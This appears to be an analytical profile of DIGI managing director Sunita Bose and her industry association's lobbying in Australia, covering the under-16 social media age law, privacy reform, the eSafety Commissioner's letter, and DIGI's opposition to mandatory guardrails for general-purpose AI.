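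She also joined the advisory board of the Young and Resilient Research Centre at Western Sydney University. The board has no formal say over policy, but its members include Samantha Yorke, who works on scams and consumer protection at ACMA, the regulator that oversees DIGI's misinformation code. Yorke used to work in public policy at Google Australia. Another member, Anne Collier, sits on safety advisory boards for Facebook, Snapchat, Twitter and YouTube.

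Most of the newspaper articles mentioned in her biographies are hard to trace, but two of her public statements can be dated precisely enough to examine. On 25 November 2024 she gave evidence to a Senate committee on the social media minimum age, and in June 2025 the eSafety Commissioner objected in writing to comments she had made in The Australian about the same law.

### The 2022 case for broad reviews

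Bose described her general view of regulation to auDA shortly after Anthony Albanese's Labor government came to power in the 2022 election. She said Australia had the second smallest technology sector in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and would need careful work on regulation to become a leading digital economy. She wanted the arms of government to coordinate their digital policies and to have a way of assessing a law's possible unintended effects on the digital economy and technology jobs.

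Bose accepted that laws "do need to be modernised" to protect people from online harm. She preferred "root and branch" reviews, which reconsider a whole area of law at once, and named three under way, on privacy, defamation and electronic surveillance. She argued that people who build the technology should help design the new laws so that those laws would still work as the technology changed.

DIGI had some reason to prefer this method. In 2019, around the time Bose arrived, it was asking Parliament to fix a surveillance law that had only just taken effect. The request for coordination is also fair, since one regulator may want platforms to learn more about their users' ages while another wants them to collect less personal data.

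Broad reviews are slow, and companies operate under the old law in the meantime. Australia began revising its Privacy Act in 2020, and the resulting amendments came in 2024. Co-design also gives companies an early role in writing the laws that will bind them, while users and parents get one only if they are invited.

DIGI supported the privacy review but opposed part of what it produced. The evidence comes from *Australia*, an article in a series on technology lobbying by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches and campaigns on corporate power. According to SOMO, DIGI defended advertising that companies target using data about people's behaviour, and opposed a "direct right of action", which would let people sue a company themselves over a breach of privacy.

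SOMO does not give DIGI's reasons. A company might reasonably fear class actions over trivial breaches, while a user might reply that no regulator has the staff to pursue every complaint. According to SOMO, in September 2023 the government supported letting people sue but rejected a right to opt out of targeted advertising. The government was therefore closer to DIGI on advertising than on lawsuits.

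### The Senate hearing of November 2024

Parliament handled the social media minimum age bill in almost the opposite way to what Bose had recommended. The bill set a minimum age of 16 for holding an account on "age-restricted social media platforms" (Parliament of Australia, *Chair's Foreword*). The government introduced it one week and wanted it passed the next. The Senate committee had three hours to question witnesses and had to report the following day (Johnson, 2024, *Social media ban all the talk in the House and the Senate*).

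Bose asked the senators to wait for a government-commissioned evaluation of age assurance (ways of checking or estimating a user's age), which was due in June 2025. She said Parliament was voting on the bill "without knowing how it will work". ABC News' *Social media sites call for Australia to delay its ban on children* has the fullest account of her evidence. DIGI wrote in its submission that the bill lacked detail on "technical implementation regarding privacy, security, human rights or regulatory cost implications", and so left too much to the discretion of the minister and the eSafety Commissioner.

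Like DIGI, almost everyone who made a submission objected to the extremely short consultation, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, the committee's own summary. James Chisholm, a deputy secretary of the communications department, said officials had consulted widely before proposing the age limit. The law would also take effect only a year after it passed, about six months after the evaluation was due, which would give platforms time to prepare. This only partly answered the objections to the process, because Parliament would still vote before it saw the evidence on whether the checks worked.

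Bose also argued that children determined to get online might go to "darker, less safe, less regulated online spaces" and might not tell a parent they had done so. This argument suits the mainstream platforms she represents, but people without that interest made it too. UNICEF Australia, where Bose once worked, told the committee that under-16s would inevitably get around the restrictions and end up in unregulated places.

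Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, replied that some children also get around alcohol and cigarette laws, and that this is no reason to do without those laws. Danielle Einstein, a clinical psychologist, pointed out that the bill left children free to use the rest of the internet, one-to-one messaging and the telephone. Who is right depends largely on how many children would move to worse sites and how many would spend less time on social media, which nobody could have known in November 2024.

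Senator Ross Cadell asked Bose how his ten-year-old stepson had been able to hold Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube accounts since the age of eight, although the platforms set a minimum age of 13. "This is an area where the industry needs to improve," Bose said. When she said that the law could compromise young people's safety, Senator Sarah Henderson called the statement outrageous and accused her of trying to protect "the big tech giants".

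Dave Sharma asked how much advertising revenue DIGI's members made from Australian children. Bose said she didn't know and wasn't familiar with a Harvard estimate that six large platforms had earned $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans under 18. Her answer is believable, since rival companies may well not share such figures with their association. But it left the senators without the number they most needed to judge how far money explained the platforms' opposition.

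### The exchange over age checks in June 2025

In the second week of June 2025, The Australian published an article about DIGI's call for more collaboration on technology policy. Bose told the paper of "persistent tensions between privacy and safety" and gave the minimum age law as an example. She said the law would require "Australians of all ages" to prove how old they were, and so give up more personal information "across a range of services".

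The eSafety Commissioner objected in a letter to Bose dated 17 June, copied to the Privacy Commissioner and a liaison officer for the communications minister, that her statement implied platforms would have to verify the age of every Australian user, "when that is not the case" (eSafety, 2025). The Commissioner added that many DIGI members considered blanket verification much more invasive than other methods they already used, and that it would be "provocative" for a platform to impose it when the law did not require it.

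The Commissioner was right about the text of the law. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, which they can do without asking everybody for proof of age. They can start with what they already know, such as that someone who opened an account in 2008 is over 16 now. For newer accounts, they can estimate age from a user's behaviour and account details, and ask for more information only if the estimate is doubtful or the user disputes it.

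Bose was making a forecast, though, and it could come true even if the law didn't require it. To find users under 16, a platform has to make some judgement about every user, including adults. It will sometimes mistake an adult for a child, and that adult will have to prove otherwise. With fines of up to about $50 million for systemic failures, a cautious company might check more people than it needs to. Bose could fairly have said that platforms would assess everyone and ask some adults for more information, but she made a stronger claim to the newspaper's readers.

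The stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with what DIGI had told the Senate seven months earlier, that the bill contained too little detail to show how it would work. If that was so, DIGI could not have been sure that the bill would mean verification for all. The phrase "across a range of services" is easier to defend, but largely because of other rules, including the online safety codes DIGI was helping to write, which require age checks on certain high-risk services.

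The law has been in force since December 2025, so the forecast can now be checked against the number of adults platforms have asked for a document, a face scan or other new information, but that number is unclear. Curtis reported in mid-2026 that other countries were copying the ban, but a government might copy a popular law without knowing much about how platforms carry it out. It is also unclear whether Bose or DIGI ever answered the Commissioner's letter.

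### General-purpose AI and the mandatory guardrails

DIGI's most substantial position on AI came in response to a government proposal of September 2024. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI, including safety testing and duties of transparency and accountability. The guardrails would bind both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. The proposal followed consultations in which the government found that Australia's existing regulation was not fit to deal with the risks of AI, according to InDaily's *Clamps on AI could mire Australia in productivity mud* (2025).

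The hard question was how to regulate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which people can use for many different tasks. A regulator can judge a system that screens job applicants by its effect on them, but can't judge a general-purpose model this way because nobody can list all its uses in advance. One solution is to treat every such model as high-risk by default.

According to SOMO, DIGI strongly recommended that the government not classify all general-purpose AI as high-risk, and asked for "further regulatory analysis" and consideration of voluntary measures. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft took a similar approach in their submissions.

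The objection has support from outside the technology industry. The University of Sydney told the government that a default label would unintentionally cover low-risk uses, and gave its own chatbots and agents as examples. The university does not sell AI models, but it had an interest in the outcome because it would have had to comply too. It also asked whether the government meant to cover every system that used a general-purpose model or only the models themselves.

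The two sides of the dispute were largely talking about different things. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an independent group, wanted the guardrails strengthened and applied to all general-purpose AI. It was worried about what people could do with a model, and the examples SOMO quotes from it include getting help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The consumer group CHOICE also wanted the government to designate all general-purpose AI as high-risk, and to create an AI Commissioner.

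In reply, DIGI told SOMO that it had not been trying to "shield high-risk use cases from regulation", and that the proposed definition would "inadvertently capture low-risk applications (such as customer service chat bots)". This is a good argument against putting heavy duties on a shop that runs a chatbot, but a much weaker one against putting them on the company that built the model, since the same model that answers questions about refunds can help someone else with a cyberattack. A rule could put the testing duties on developers, including DIGI members Google, Meta and Microsoft, and leave the shop mostly alone.

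### The economic figures

DIGI also made an economic case, citing research that estimated widespread AI adoption would add between $170 billion and $600 billion a year to Australian GDP by 2030. It warned that national regulation would affect whether the country could get these benefits and stay competitive. SOMO reports that Microsoft paid for the research. Microsoft had a direct interest in how Australia regulated AI, and had joined DIGI by May 2024, before the government published its proposal.

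This estimate deserves caution for reasons other than its funding, which does not by itself make it wrong. The top of the range is more than three times the bottom. In its submission, Microsoft cited research it had also funded, through the Tech Council of Australia, for a gain of $115 billion a year by 2030, well below the lowest figure DIGI quoted. The two studies may have measured different things, but a government official reading both submissions would have had trouble telling roughly how much money was at stake.

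More important, neither figure is an estimate of what the guardrails would cost. To estimate that, an economist would have to compare AI adoption with and without them. If the rules delayed a few risky uses, most of the gain would remain, and if they made people trust AI more, adoption might even rise. DIGI's warning depends on regulation slowing adoption substantially, and a figure for the total benefit cannot show that it would.

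### SOMO's criticism and the government's decision

SOMO complains more broadly that the largest companies can each make their own submission and then have several associations make similar ones. On the guardrails, it counts at least eight groups on the industry's side, including DIGI, the Tech Council, the Business Council of Australia and the US Chamber of Commerce. Google or Microsoft belongs to or supports most of these groups. John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, compares the network to an octopus.

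The overlap matters because an official who receives ten similar submissions may mistake them for ten independent opinions, but it doesn't make DIGI's position insincere. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, told SOMO that its agreement with large firms on privacy reflected shared views and not advocacy for any one member. AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported "clear, risk-based regulations" so long as they stayed flexible enough for innovation. An industry association exists to put its members' case, and officials can allow for that because DIGI's submissions name its members.

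In August 2025, an interim report by the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended relying on existing laws where possible, with technology-specific rules "as a last resort" (*Harnessing data and digital technology*, 2025). According to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*, the commission also wanted the government to review current rules for gaps and pause the mandatory guardrails.

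This was close to DIGI's earlier request for more analysis first. DIGI had made a submission to the same inquiry on 20 June, about six weeks before the interim report, but the timing does not prove that DIGI influenced the report, since the Commission could easily have reached the same view on its own. Others urged the government to go further. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney told the Commission that Australia needed a "proactive regulatory response" to make sure that individuals shared in the gains from AI and that the harms were addressed (HTI 2025).

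By the end of 2025 the government had dropped the guardrails and was developing a national AI strategy instead. SOMO presents this as a success for the technology lobby. It may have been one, but the government had also received the Productivity Commission's advice, and SOMO offers no direct evidence of why ministers changed their minds.

### Bose's own remarks and DIGI's later statements

The arguments about guardrails were DIGI's. Bose herself does not seem to have spoken publicly about AI safety (keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) or alignment (getting such systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). As managing director, she presumably approved DIGI's submissions, but that shows what she was prepared to put forward for its members, not what she personally thought.

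Bose kept to general terms even when discussing productivity. In DIGI (2025), a June press release that did not mention AI, she said "responsibly harnessing data and digital technology" would be a priority for the government. She asked for policies that addressed safety, privacy and access while preserving the convenience people rely on. The release accompanied the Oxford Economics study of consumer surplus, which estimated the total for all Australian households at $82 billion a year, up from $44 billion in 2019. About a quarter of the increase came from inflation, which makes a free service worth more relative to everything else.

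She came closest to the subject at the Senate hearing. Jacqui Lambie, an independent senator, asked why platforms did not use their algorithms to keep harmful material away from children, and said that only greed was stopping them. Bose replied that algorithms already protected young people, for example by filtering out nudity. "We need to see continued investment in algorithms," she said, so that they would handle harmful content better. She was talking about the systems that sort and recommend posts, many of which use machine learning, so her answer gives little indication of her views on more capable AI.

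In a submission on cultural policy in June 2026, two months before Bose was due to leave, DIGI wrote that AI was changing how people make, distribute and discover creative work, with "both opportunities and challenges" for creators. It asked the government to stay flexible while "AI-enabled discovery tools" developed. It also argued that local-content rules were "not feasible" because online services respond to what each user searches for and chooses, whereas broadcasters push the same programme to everyone.

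Platforms do differ from broadcasters, but DIGI overstates the difference. A TikTok user who opens the app and watches whatever comes next has not searched for anything, and the company's software has selected much of what they see. If platforms can adjust their software to show children less nudity, as Bose told the Senate they do, they can presumably adjust it to show adults more Australian music. Users might dislike the result, and DIGI warned of unintended consequences for them and for creators. That is a better argument against such a rule than the claim that platforms could not carry it out.
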